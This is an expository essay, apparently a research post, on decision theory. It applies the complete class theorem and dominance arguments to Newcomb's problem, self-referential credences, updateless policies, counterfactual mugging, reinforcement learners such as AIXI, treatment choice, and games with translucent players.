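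Allan Gibbard and William Harper give a test for that independence. According to Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, they count a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given one act exactly when it would hold given the other. The state in which the box is full passes this test in the "always" rows and fails it in the other two. Gibbard and Harper's formula for expected utility weights each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I did this, that state would hold". In Newcomb's problem these probabilities are the f + a and f + c above. An evidential theorist instead uses the conditional probabilities of 99% and 1%, whose difference of 0.98 easily exceeds the threshold.

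### The agent's policy as an input

The one-boxer replies that the prediction depends partly on what the agent would do. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, notes that a predictor who knows the agent's decision process and all its inputs can simulate the process. The simulation and the choice are then two runs of the same computation, so holding the contents fixed while varying the choice means imagining that this computation gives different results on the same input. On this view, "accurate" describes how the predictor's method makes the contents depend on the agent's policy. This dependence does not involve backward causation, and the agent may know about the method before she chooses.

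A two-boxer can agree that the agent's earlier disposition affected the prediction but deny that her present act does. If she is disposed to one-box, the million is already in the box, and she loses 1,000 by one-boxing. Lewis knew that one-boxers usually leave richer, but thought this proved nothing, because the predictor had rewarded them in advance. Price quotes him as calling the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

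The complete class theorem cannot settle which list of states to use. Its proof requires the probability of each state to be the same for every policy. An agent who accepts the four-state list with a = 0.99 and c = 0.01 can meet this requirement, because learning her own choice need not change her credence in any state. An agent who lists only the contents has an overall credence that the box is full, but learning her choice would move it to 99% or 1%. Under CDT, she uses the overall credence for both acts. That is right if the kind of independence that matters is causal, which the one-boxer denies.

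Causal independence has critics on other grounds too. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees that Newcomb cases support CDT but thinks that examples by Arif Ahmed support EDT, and proposes a new account meant to handle both. Kment evaluates an act by considering possible worlds where the agent performs it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.

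Price questions what it means for a choice to influence something. Lewis held that rational credences normally follow known chances, but that someone with a reliable crystal ball should trust the ball instead. Price argues that this exception is hard to reconcile with Lewis's two-boxing, and suggests that an agent's causal beliefs should by definition guide her conditional credences. Newcomb's problem then becomes a case of strange causation, so "accurate" can have a high probability even on a causal reading. Price recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of the problem and two-boxing in more realistic ones.

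Whether one-boxing is better depends on how much more the predictor knows about the choice than the agent does. In Hoang's version, the predictor uses its data to estimate the probability that Alice will one-box, and fills the box with that probability. Hoang compares expected rewards conditional on each act, as EDT does. If Alice thinks the predictor knows no more about her choice than she does, its estimate equals her credence whatever she chooses, and two-boxing is better. If she thinks it is nearly omniscient, one-boxing is better.

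With the usual prizes, the predictor needs only a little extra knowledge to make one-boxing the better choice. Suppose Alice considers both acts equally likely and expects the predictor's data to move its estimate that she will one-box to either 60% or 40%. If she one-boxes, the estimate was probably the higher one, so the chance of a full box is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she two-boxes, it is 0.48. The difference of 0.04 is forty times the threshold of 0.001. If the data moved the estimate by only one percentage point either way, the difference would be 0.0004 and she should take both boxes. A causal theorist would object to this calculation because it treats the act as evidence about an estimate that the act cannot affect.

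### Facts that depend on beliefs

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, raises a more general problem about how probability is justified. He pictures the world as a network in which arrows lead from each fact to the facts it influences, with the agent as one node. She observes the facts upstream of her, which are in her past, and at least partly controls the facts downstream, which are in her future. He calls everything else "space-like separated" from her, a term from relativity. The order of the facts is logical and need not match their order in time, so a one-boxer could place yesterday's prediction downstream of today's choice.

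One standard defence of Bayesian probability is that anyone who departs from it could switch to other credences that predict better in every possible world. This assumes that switching does not change the facts. Garrabrant concludes that the defence covers only facts that do not depend on whether she believes them. It still covers much of her reasoning about the future, because what she will observe also depends on facts outside her influence.

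Belief-dependent facts are common. Believing that you are confident can make you confident. A prediction market on the proposition "the last bet in this market will be under 50%" undermines the usual advice to bet your true probability. Garrabrant gives the example "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." He suggests that such sentences may explain why logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to logical statements, seem not to be entirely Bayesian.

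A critic replied that theorems such as Cox's, which derives probability theory as an extension of ordinary logic, do not involve time. The critic added that most future facts, such as the date on which the Sun engulfs the Earth, do not depend on anyone's beliefs, and thought that Bayesian theory can handle the remaining cases by including the agent in the model.

This last point is correct as a claim about description. An observer who knows that your credence in Garrabrant's sentence is 0.3 can be certain that the sentence is true. You can also model how its truth depends on your credence, as the four-state table does for the contents of the box. But such a model only shows what would follow from each credence. It does not restore the argument that coherent credences predict better in every world, because changing your credence can change which world you are in.

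### When incoherent credences are more accurate

The philosopher Michael Caie used this problem to argue against *probabilism*, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. The defence that Garrabrant criticises is an argument for probabilism that applies dominance to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* explains that, on this argument, a set of credences is irrational if some other set would be better however the world turned out. If "better" means a lower squared error, then for every set that violates the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is better in every world.

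In a paper on accuracy and coherence, Joyce (2009) lists additivity among the conditions for coherence. Additivity implies that the credences in a sentence L and its negation must sum to 1. On a graph, the coherent pairs form the line segment from (1, 0), which is perfectly accurate if L is true, to (0, 1), which is perfectly accurate if L is false. For any point off the segment, the nearest point on it is closer to both ends, and so has less error whether L is true or false.

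Now let L be the sentence "your credence in this sentence is below one half". The table compares three pairs of credences by total squared error.

| Credences in L and in its negation | Error if L is true | Error if L is false | Error the agent actually incurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the truth of L is held fixed, the coherent pair (0.25, 0.75) dominates the incoherent pair (0.5, 1), with an error 0.125 lower whether L is true or false. But switching to the coherent pair lowers the agent's credence in L below one half, which makes L true and raises her error from 0.25 to 1.125.

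The incoherent pair (0.5, 1) has half the total error of the best coherent pair. Suppose the agent's credence in L is x and her credence in its negation is 1 − x. If x is below one half, L is true and the total error is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. If x is at least one half, L is false and the total error is 2x², which is at least 0.5.

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie concludes that being coherent is not always the best way to represent the world accurately. Caie also criticised Bas van Fraassen's argument from calibration, which Mahtani explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* (2014). A set of credences is calibrated if, roughly, the agent's credence in claims of a given type matches the proportion of those claims that are true.

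The dispute resembles the one over Newcomb's problem. The incoherent pair is inadmissible if the states are truth values, but it is the best available choice if the states are the ways in which truth depends on credence. The case for dominance is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because the truth of L depends by definition on the agent's present credence, while the choice of boxes comes too late to affect the prediction.

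### Judging beliefs and judging the act of adopting them

Hilary Greaves used similar cases to question whether rational belief is a matter of maximising accuracy. Konek and Levinstein (2017) discuss the most troubling one in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out. If she believes what she sees, x is 1, each child has an even chance of coming out, and her best credence about each is 0.5. Her total squared error is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could make herself certain that there was no child in front of her, all ten would come out. She could predict this perfectly, so her total squared error would be 1, all from her false belief about the first child.

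Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe and thinks taking it would be irrational, although it would make Emily's beliefs more accurate overall. CDT does not rule out taking it, because her belief causes the children's behaviour.

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves conflates two evaluations. Adopting a credence is an act, and acts are good if they make the world the way the agent wants it. If Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is the best act. A state of belief is good if it fits the world. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a detective writes down what a man buys. If she writes "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in her record, and making him buy butter would not improve her record-keeping. On their account, a person is epistemically irrational if, given her evidence, she ought to estimate that some other credences are more accurate than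 her own. Emily is irrational in this sense if she takes the bribe, because she still has conclusive evidence that a child is in front of her.

The test assumes that people know their own credences and defer to known chances. When the chance of a proposition depends on someone's credence in it, her credence passes only if it equals the resulting chance. Konek and Levinstein apply the test to two cases from Greaves and one of their own. In the first, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. In the second, Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who dislikes confidence. Their own case, which resembles one of Caie's, modifies Alice's so that the boss's decision switches abruptly when her credence reaches one half.

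| Case | Chance of success at credence x | Credences that pass the test | Credences with the lowest expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | x | All | 0 and 1 |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Modified promotion | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None | 0.5 |

If the chance varies continuously with the credence, at least one credence passes, because a continuous curve from one side of the unit square to the opposite side must meet the diagonal. In the modified case, the chance jumps from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it.

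Caie's sentence has the same jump. An agent with credences of 0.5 in L and 1 in its negation knows that L is false, so she ought to regard credences of 0 and 1 as more accurate. Her incoherent credences are therefore irrational on this account, but so is every coherent pair. Konek and Levinstein accept this and compare it with a choice between two buttons whose payoffs depend on the agent's preferences, so that the one she prefers always pays less. They think the world can make rationality impossible. Their account avoids endorsing incoherence, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer coherent credences in this case, since those are irrational too.

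Others doubt that the agent should treat her credence in the ordinary way here. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that she should suspend judgment about such a sentence. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that she should not bet in line with her credences, which would block a Dutch book argument. Caie, in a 2018 chapter, argues that maximising expected accuracy often implies that all credences are rational or none are, or gives no verdict, roughly because an agent's credences often leave out the dependence hypotheses needed to evaluate them.

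Hoang proves a related result about choices. Alice faces n boxes and is convinced that a predictor knows the probability she gives to choosing each one. The predictor puts a prize in the lowest-numbered box to which she gives a probability of at most 1/n. Alice can work out which box that is, yet she gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to choosing a different one. The result does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because AIXI's environment can respond to its past data and actual decisions but not to its uncertainty about what it will decide. Hoang points out that an embedded agent lacks this protection, because something else in its environment can analyse it.

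## The theorem applied to whole policies

Each row of the four-state table for Newcomb's problem is a function from the agent's act to the contents of the opaque box. The agent chooses the input but does not influence which function is actual. The same approach works when she chooses a policy. If we take the states to be policy-dependent environments, the classical proof works almost unchanged and supports the kind of choice UDT recommends.

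### Statement and proof

Suppose the agent has finitely many deterministic policies and thinks any of the environments e₁, …, eₙ might be the actual one. Let eⱼ(f) be her utility in environment eⱼ if her policy is f. The payoff vector of f is (e₁(f), …, eₙ(f)).

She can also randomise. She tosses a coin before anything reacts to her and adopts the policy it selects, and any copies and predictors then respond to that policy. If μ(f) is the probability that she adopts f, her expected utility in environment eⱼ is

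eⱼ(μ) = Σ_f μ(f) eⱼ(f)

so payoffs average linearly, as the classical proof requires. (This could fail if a predictor detected the mixing and responded to it.)

Under these assumptions, a mixture μ\* is admissible if and only if there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ, summing to 1, such that μ\* maximizes Σⱼ wⱼ eⱼ(μ) among the available mixtures. In other words, μ\* is ex ante optimal for some prior that gives every environment a positive probability.

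The set S of available payoff vectors consists of all the averages of finitely many points, so it is convex, closed and bounded. The separating-hyperplane argument therefore applies as before, and every admissible mixture is optimal for some weights. Since S has finitely many corners, Blackwell and Girshick's theorem lets us choose weights that are all positive. The converse also carries over, so any mixture that is optimal for all-positive weights is admissible.

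The proof needs only a table of numbers, with a row for each policy and a column for each environment. It doesn't matter whether an entry comes from an ordinary test or from a predictor that has read the agent's source code. Once the agent has weights for the environments, she also doesn't need to randomize between policies. The value of a mixture is an average of the values of its policies, so if the mixture is optimal, each policy in it is optimal too.

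Transparent Newcomb gives a small example. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two perfect predictors she faces. One fills the second box if she would one-box on seeing it full, and the other fills it if she would one-box on seeing it empty.

| Policy | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One-box only if the box is full | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
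| One-box only if the box is empty | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Always two-box | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Always one-boxing dominates always two-boxing, which is what an agent does if she follows CDT or EDT after looking at the boxes. It also dominates the policy of one-boxing only if the box is full. The remaining two policies, always one-boxing and one-boxing only if the box is empty, are admissible, and always one-boxing is optimal if the first predictor has weight at least 1/1,001. So dominance can rule out some policies even when a predictor is present, at least with a list of environments as short as this one.

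### The connection with UDT

In McAllister's statement of UDT, the value of an input-output mapping f is the sum of M(f, E) U(E) over all the ways E that a list of programs might run. M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E if the agent implemented f. If each program is one of our environments and returns a definite outcome for each policy, and U is a weighted sum of the utilities of those outcomes, the formula reduces to Σⱼ wⱼ eⱼ(f). *SUDT*, a simplified finite model of UDT, likewise puts a probability distribution over a set of possible worlds and recommends the policy with the highest expected utility.

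Both accounts begin with the prior, whereas the theorem begins with an admissible policy and produces a prior for which UDT would recommend it. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski uses this result to defend a policy chosen by bargaining among hypotheses. The policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one hypothesis without being worse for another, so it maximises expected utility for some prior. Demski points out that this prior need not be the agent's "honest prior".

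Evaluating policies like this does not require accepting UDT. The agent in the theorem adopts her policy before anything reacts to it, so the reactions are ordinary effects of her choice. According to LessWrong's article on UDT, a CDT agent would commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if she could do so before Omega made its copy of her. If asked after the copying but before she learned the result of the toss, she would refuse, because her commitment could no longer influence the copy. An EDT agent would normally still commit at that point, since she would treat her decision as evidence about what the copy does. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of causal decision theory that does not condition on some observations. The theories differ much less on which policy is best in advance than on whether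 the agent should still follow it after seeing tails.

The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that the table has entries for policies the agent will never adopt. A deterministic program implements exactly one policy, and which one is a logical fact, so asking what would have happened under another policy means asking about something impossible. The theorem takes the answers to such questions as given. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai assigns these questions to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and says that reasoning under logical uncertainty is an open problem.

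### What Wald's framework already contained

Wald's decision theory already involved choosing a whole policy in advance. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski explains that Wald's statistical decision functions map every possible sample to an action. Wald judged each function before the sample was drawn, by its average result in each state across all possible samples. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that this method applies whatever the sampling process is and whatever the decision-maker knows about it.

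In Wald's setting, though, an action matters only if the agent makes the observation that triggers it. Under a prior π, the expected utility of a deterministic policy f is

Σₓ Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ) u(θ, f(x))

The outer sum has one term for each observation x, and f(x) appears only in that term, so the agent can find the best policy by maximising each term separately. Dividing the term for x by the total probability of x turns it into expected utility after a Bayesian update on x, without changing which action is best. An agent who plans everything in advance will therefore choose the same actions as an agent who updates as she goes, except when there are ties or when the prior gives an observation zero probability.

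In Dai's example of this agreement, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw an AI system must state the probability that the ball will be red. The system aims for the best average logarithmic score, and its algorithm has no explicit updating step. The best policy still gives a probability of 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same as Bayes' theorem.

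The payoff can now depend on what the policy would do on observations that never occur. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, represents this by adding a third kind of node to game trees. Standard trees have nodes where the player chooses and nodes where the branch is random. At the new nodes, the branch depends on the player's strategy for a particular situation, whether or not she has ever been in it. The post compares these nodes to "telepathic robots", which read the player's mind but have no goals of their own.

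With such nodes, the agent can no longer optimise one observation at a time. LessWrong's article describes a case where someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between 10 and 20. A simulation determines what the agent would have chosen on the other result, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. Always taking 20 earns 20 on either result, always taking 10 earns 10, and the two remaining policies earn 0, so always taking 20 dominates the other three. But an agent that optimises only its present choice will take 10 if it expects that it would have taken 10 on the other result. Dai revised his first version of UDT because it could make this mistake.

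Learning algorithms have a related problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action. In environments that depend on the policy, these learners may fail to converge to an optimal policy, and they can converge only to a *ratifiable* one, meaning that no other action would do better given that the agent follows the policy. For example, a learner might play Newcomb's problem repeatedly and sometimes explore at random. If the predictor knows the learner's policy but not when it will explore, two-boxing earns 1,000 more on average than one-boxing, whatever the policy is. The learner therefore learns to two-box and earns about 1,000 a round, although a policy of one-boxing would earn about 1,000,000.

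### Counterfactual mugging, worked twice

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's policy is whether she would pay Omega if the coin lands tails, so there are two deterministic policies. There are also two natural ways to list the states.

| Policy | State: tails | State: heads | Single state: a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If heads and tails are separate states, paying is better in heads and worse in tails, so both policies are admissible. Let h be the weight on heads. Paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100, so paying is optimal when h is at least 1/101 and refusing is optimal when h is at most 1/101. Mixtures of the two policies are also admissible, but they are optimal only when h is 1/101.

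If the coin is instead a known chance within a single state, we average over it before comparing policies. Paying is then worth 4,950 and refusing 0, so paying dominates refusing. But with only one state, "dominates" just means "has a higher expected utility", so the argument for paying adds nothing to Nesov's original calculation.

We can treat both analyses as special cases of one in which the agent is unsure how the coin is biased. Each state is then a possible chance q of heads, and paying is worth 10,100q − 100. If she considers chances of 10%, 50% and 90% possible, paying is worth 910, 4,950 and 8,990, so it dominates refusing. Refusing becomes admissible if she also considers a chance below 1/101 possible. Treating tails and heads as separate states is equivalent to considering only the chances 0 and 1. Paying therefore dominates refusing as long as the agent knows that the chance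 of heads is at least about 1%, even if she doesn't know that the coin is fair.

### Known chance or part of the state

Wald's practice supports using a single state. He averaged over the chances of sampling within each state, but not over the states themselves. The inspector's payoff vectors are averages of the same kind, with the test's 80% accuracy taken as known. If the fairness of Omega's coin is equally well established, it seems reasonable to average over the coin toss in the same way.

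Demski, however, wanted a foundation for Bayesian reasoning that assumed no probabilities at the start, which was the reason for splitting each state until it determined what the agent would observe. The same procedure makes heads and tails separate states in counterfactual mugging, so refusing becomes admissible. Assuming fewer probabilities therefore weakens the theorem's case against refusing.

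This happens without a predictor too. If we split the inspector's states so that each one also fixes the test result, there are four: a sound part that passes, a sound part that fails, a faulty part that passes and a faulty part that fails. Shipping only on a fail earns 0, 10, 0 and −10 in these states. Another policy could match it in the second state only by shipping every part that fails, and in the third only by never shipping a part that passes, so the policy is no longer dominated. It is still a bad way to use a test that is right 80% of the time. We object to it because of what we know about the test, and dominance reflects that knowledge only if we build it into the states.

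Nesov's postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging* makes the single state harder to defend. Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The 50% is then not a physical chance and can only measure what the agent did not know before the toss. Wald's framework has no place for such ignorance within a state, so it belongs in a prior over states. Averaging inside a single state would still amount to using that prior.

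The theorem therefore supports the form of updateless choice, since an agent who doesn't want a dominated policy should choose one that is ex ante optimal for some weights on environments, and can do so without updating. But it does not show that refusing Omega is irrational. Refusing is optimal for an agent who gives heads a weight of, say, 0.5%, and such an agent still gives every state a positive weight. The case against refusing depends on the additional premise that heads should have a weight of about one half, which most people would accept before the toss.

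Even someone who accepts that the coin was fair might reject this premise, because the weights need not be degrees of belief. Multiplying all the utilities in one environment by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying its weight by ten and rescaling. Demski remarks in the comments on *Geometric UDT* that probabilities in UDT feel more like a "caring measure", a measure of how much the agent cares about each possible branch. A person who gives heads almost no weight may not care about a world that she now knows is not hers.

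### Utilities over combined outcomes

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, took this idea further in the comments on Demski's *Complete Class*. In his version, agents have no probabilities, only utility functions over *combined outcomes*, each of which specifies what happens in every possible world. The agents follow UDT, choosing a policy for the combined outcome it produces, so observations need no special treatment. In counterfactual mugging, the agent only has to decide whether she prefers the pair (−100, 10,000) or (0, 0).

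Dai's 2009 post had already allowed for this. He wrote that if an agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over programs and a utility function for each program can represent those preferences. In general, representing the agent's preferences requires a utility function on the whole list of execution histories, and the representation with probabilities is a special case.

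The general case includes preferences that no prior can reproduce. Suppose an agent values a combined outcome by its worse component and can choose among the earlier acts, with payoffs (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). She prefers (2, 2) to a coin toss between the other two, because either result of the toss is worth only 1 to her. The classical argument against (2, 2) was that the coin toss averages 5.5 in each world. That argument gives her no reason to adopt a prior over worlds, because it assumes that she evaluates each world separately, and she doesn't.

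Slepnev applies the theorem to two agents instead of two environments. Suppose two agents with utility functions U and V over combined outcomes merge into one. If the merger is Pareto-optimal, Slepnev points out, the new agent must act as if it maximised aU + bV for some a and b. The proof is the same as for environments. When U depends only on the tails world and V only on the heads world, a and b serve as a prior, and the merged agent pays Omega if b/(a + b) is at least 1/101. Slepnev acknowledges that his theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b".

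Slepnev also thought that Demski and Garrabrant might be overestimating the usefulness of probabilities, and mentioned the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty will wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she will not remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. Suppose she can buy a ticket for c at each waking that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Her policy is either to buy or not to buy, and she gives heads and tails equal weight. If she cares about her total winnings, buying is worth 1 − c on heads and −2c on tails, so she should buy when c is below 1/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, buying on tails costs her only c, so she should buy when c is below 1/2. Her utility function over combined outcomes determines the "probability" she appears to have. The coin is a fact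 she cannot influence, so by Garrabrant's criterion the usual defence of Bayesian probability ought to apply to it.

Demski replied that the justification still seems to rest on Pareto improvements, whether one speaks of probabilities, caring or plain utility. Garrabrant objected that such arguments may fail once the agent correctly accounts for what she controls. Demski thought the real issue was whether the complete class theorem makes sense in a logical setting that allows self-referential sentences. Slepnev had no answer, but suspected that updateless reasoning might need a replacement for first-order logic. Reasoning in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, already involves updating, in the sense that one can learn that a sentence is true.

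## How little admissibility excludes when the environment can react in any way

The theorem for whole policies holds for any finite list of environments. In the transparent Newcomb example, the list had only two environments, and dominance ruled out always two-boxing. An agent that knows little about how its surroundings respond to it would need a longer list, and on a long enough list every policy is admissible.

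### An environment for every policy

Suppose an agent has three deterministic policies, A, B and C, and its list includes, for each policy, an environment that gives 1 to that policy and 0 to the other two.

| Policy | Environment favouring A | Environment favouring B | Environment favouring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither B nor C dominates A, because both do worse than A in the environment that favours A. Likewise, neither B nor C is dominated by the other two policies, because each has an environment that favours it. The argument works for any number of deterministic policies. Adding more environments doesn't change the result, because a dominating policy would have to do at least as well in all of them.

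Mixtures are also admissible. A mixture that adopts A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c has the payoff vector (a, b, c). To dominate it, another mixture would need at least one higher entry and no lower ones, which is impossible because the entries of both vectors sum to 1.

The complete class theorem still holds here, but the only complete class is the set of all policies. Every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives each environment a positive probability. For example, if the list contains only the three environments in the table, a uniform prior gives every policy the same expected value, 1/3.

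In transparent Newcomb, always two-boxing earned 1,000 from each of the two possible predictors and always one-boxing earned 1,000,000. If we add an environment that pays 1 to an agent whose policy is always to two-box, and nothing to anyone else, always two-boxing becomes admissible. But it is optimal only under a prior that gives the new environment at least 999,000 times the combined weight of the two predictors. The new environment is implausible and little is at stake in it, but dominance does not depend on either fact. Allowing only extensional problems would not exclude this environment, because it responds only to what the agent would do.

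### Reinforcement learners

These environments reward the agent according to its whole policy, much as a predictor would, but an environment that reacts only to what the agent actually does can have the same effect. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for reinforcement learners, agents that learn from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its policy gives an action for every possible history, and the policy's value in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

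A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if it is admissible when those environments are the states. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in a class that contains every computable environment. Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy is also Pareto optimal in that class.

Suppose a rival dominated some policy π. The rival would have a higher value in at least one environment, so the two policies must act differently after some history that both can produce. Take a shortest such history. Now consider an environment that gives the observations and rewards in that history whatever the agent does, and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is π's, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it does not dominate π. For example, if the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the policies first differ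 at the third step, π is ahead by 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They are simple because each needs to store only one history and one action, which a program can do even if no program can compute π. They do not predict anything either, because what the agent sees in this class never depends on its later actions. The class therefore excludes transparent Newcomb.

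In any one buddy environment, π does no better than other policies that take the same action after the stored history. But for each rival there is some buddy environment in which π does better, so no rival dominates π. In the inspector's problem, splitting the states made it admissible to ship only on a fail for the same reason.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to policies that randomise. If π and a rival policy differ after some history, π gives some action a higher probability than the rival does, and the buddy environment rewards that action.

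Requiring a policy to be Bayes-optimal for some prior excludes hardly anything more. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives every environment in the class some weight. It puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after any deviation. As long as the expected future reward from following π is above some small ε, the expected reward from deviating is below ε, so the agent continues to follow π. It never learns whether deviating would really have ended its rewards, because following π produces the same observations either way.

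Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An agent with the dogmatic prior for π will follow π and average 1/3 per bit, although guessing at random would average 1/2. If the agent cares about only finitely many steps, then for every policy there is a prior of this kind that makes it the only optimal policy at every history the policy can reach. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior.

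### Choosing a treatment from incomplete evidence

A similar result holds in statistics, where nothing reacts to the decision-maker. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study choices between a new treatment and the status quo when even unlimited data might not reveal which is better. One of their examples is a government that has estimates of a programme's effect in other countries.

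With a single neighbouring country, the estimate of the programme's effect there has a normally distributed error, and the effect at home may differ from the neighbour's by up to some known gap. If the neighbour's true effect is smaller than the gap, the home effect could be positive or negative. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every decision rule is admissible in this setting, including the perverse rule of adopting the programme only if it seems to have harmed the neighbour.

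Suppose a rule d′ dominates a rule d. Consider a neighbour effect that leaves the sign of the home effect open. The data have the same distribution whether the home effect is positive or negative, so each rule has the same probability of adopting the programme in both cases. To dominate d, d′ must adopt at least as often as d if the home effect is positive and at most as often if it is negative, so the two rules must adopt equally often. This holds for an interval of neighbour effects, and with normal errors it implies that the rules agree on almost all possible data, so d′ cannot dominate d.

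If the gap is zero, admissibility excludes many rules. By a theorem of Karlin and Rubin (1956), every admissible rule then adopts the programme when the estimate is above some cut-off, so tossing a coin is dominated. But a gap of 0.001 makes every rule admissible again. The perverse rule does better than adopting on a positive estimate only if the home and neighbour effects have opposite signs, and the home effect is then smaller than 0.001. The perverse rule can do enormous damage in other states, but it is not dominated, because it does slightly better in these.

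The result depends on the distribution of the errors. Montiel Olea and colleagues give an example in which the error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the gap is 1. The home effect must then be positive if the estimate is above 2 and negative if it is below −2. Following the estimate in these cases and tossing a coin otherwise dominates always tossing a coin. With normal errors, no estimate could rule out either sign.

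They also compare rules by *regret*, which is how far a rule falls short of the best choice for a given state. For each neighbour effect, they take the rule's worst expected regret over all the home effects possible given that neighbour effect, and then look for dominance among these worst cases. Tossing a coin is dominated on this test. But the test requires the extra assumption that one should be pessimistic about whatever the data cannot reveal.

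### Players who react to each other's choices

Other agents have their own payoffs, which might limit how they react. Classical game theory treats the other players' strategies much as Wald treated states, in that a player is uncertain about them but does not influence them. A strategy is a *best response* if it has the highest expected utility given some belief about what the others will do. By a separating-hyperplane argument like the one for the complete class theorem, a strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when no other strategy or mixture of strategies is strictly better against everything the others might do. If the players also commonly believe that everyone is rational, the strategies they may play are those that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Dekel and Siniscalchi, 2015) describes this equivalence as a well-known example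 of what the field studies.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) drops the assumption that a player's choice leaves the others' strategies unchanged. A *translucent* player may believe that the others would change strategy if she did. In one example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other, and each firm's decision might leak. Say that a firm gains 1 by suing and loses 100 if the other sues. If a firm thinks that its decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that a leak would provoke a lawsuit in return, suing is worth 1 − 100ε, so it should not sue if it thinks ε is above 1%.

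Ordinary dominance no longer shows that a strategy is irrational for such players. Halpern and Pass replace it with *minimax dominance*. A strategy σ′ minimax dominates σ if the worst payoff from σ′ is better than the best payoff from σ:

min over τ of u(σ′, τ) > max over τ of u(σ, τ)

where τ ranges over the strategies the other players might use.

The table gives one player's payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

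| Her choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Defection dominates cooperation in the ordinary sense, since it gives a player 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. It does not minimax dominate cooperation, because cooperation's best payoff of 3 exceeds defection's worst payoff of 1. A player who believes that the other will match her choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. Cooperation is not minimax dominated in any Prisoner's Dilemma, since mutual cooperation is always better for a player than mutual defection.

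More generally, if nothing minimax dominates σ, a player can justify σ by believing that the others will do what is best for her if she plays it and what is worst for her if she plays anything else. This belief justifies σ in the same way that an environment favouring one policy justifies that policy, but the other players can only choose among the payoffs in the game. If σ′ minimax dominates σ, no belief about the others' reactions can make σ rational.

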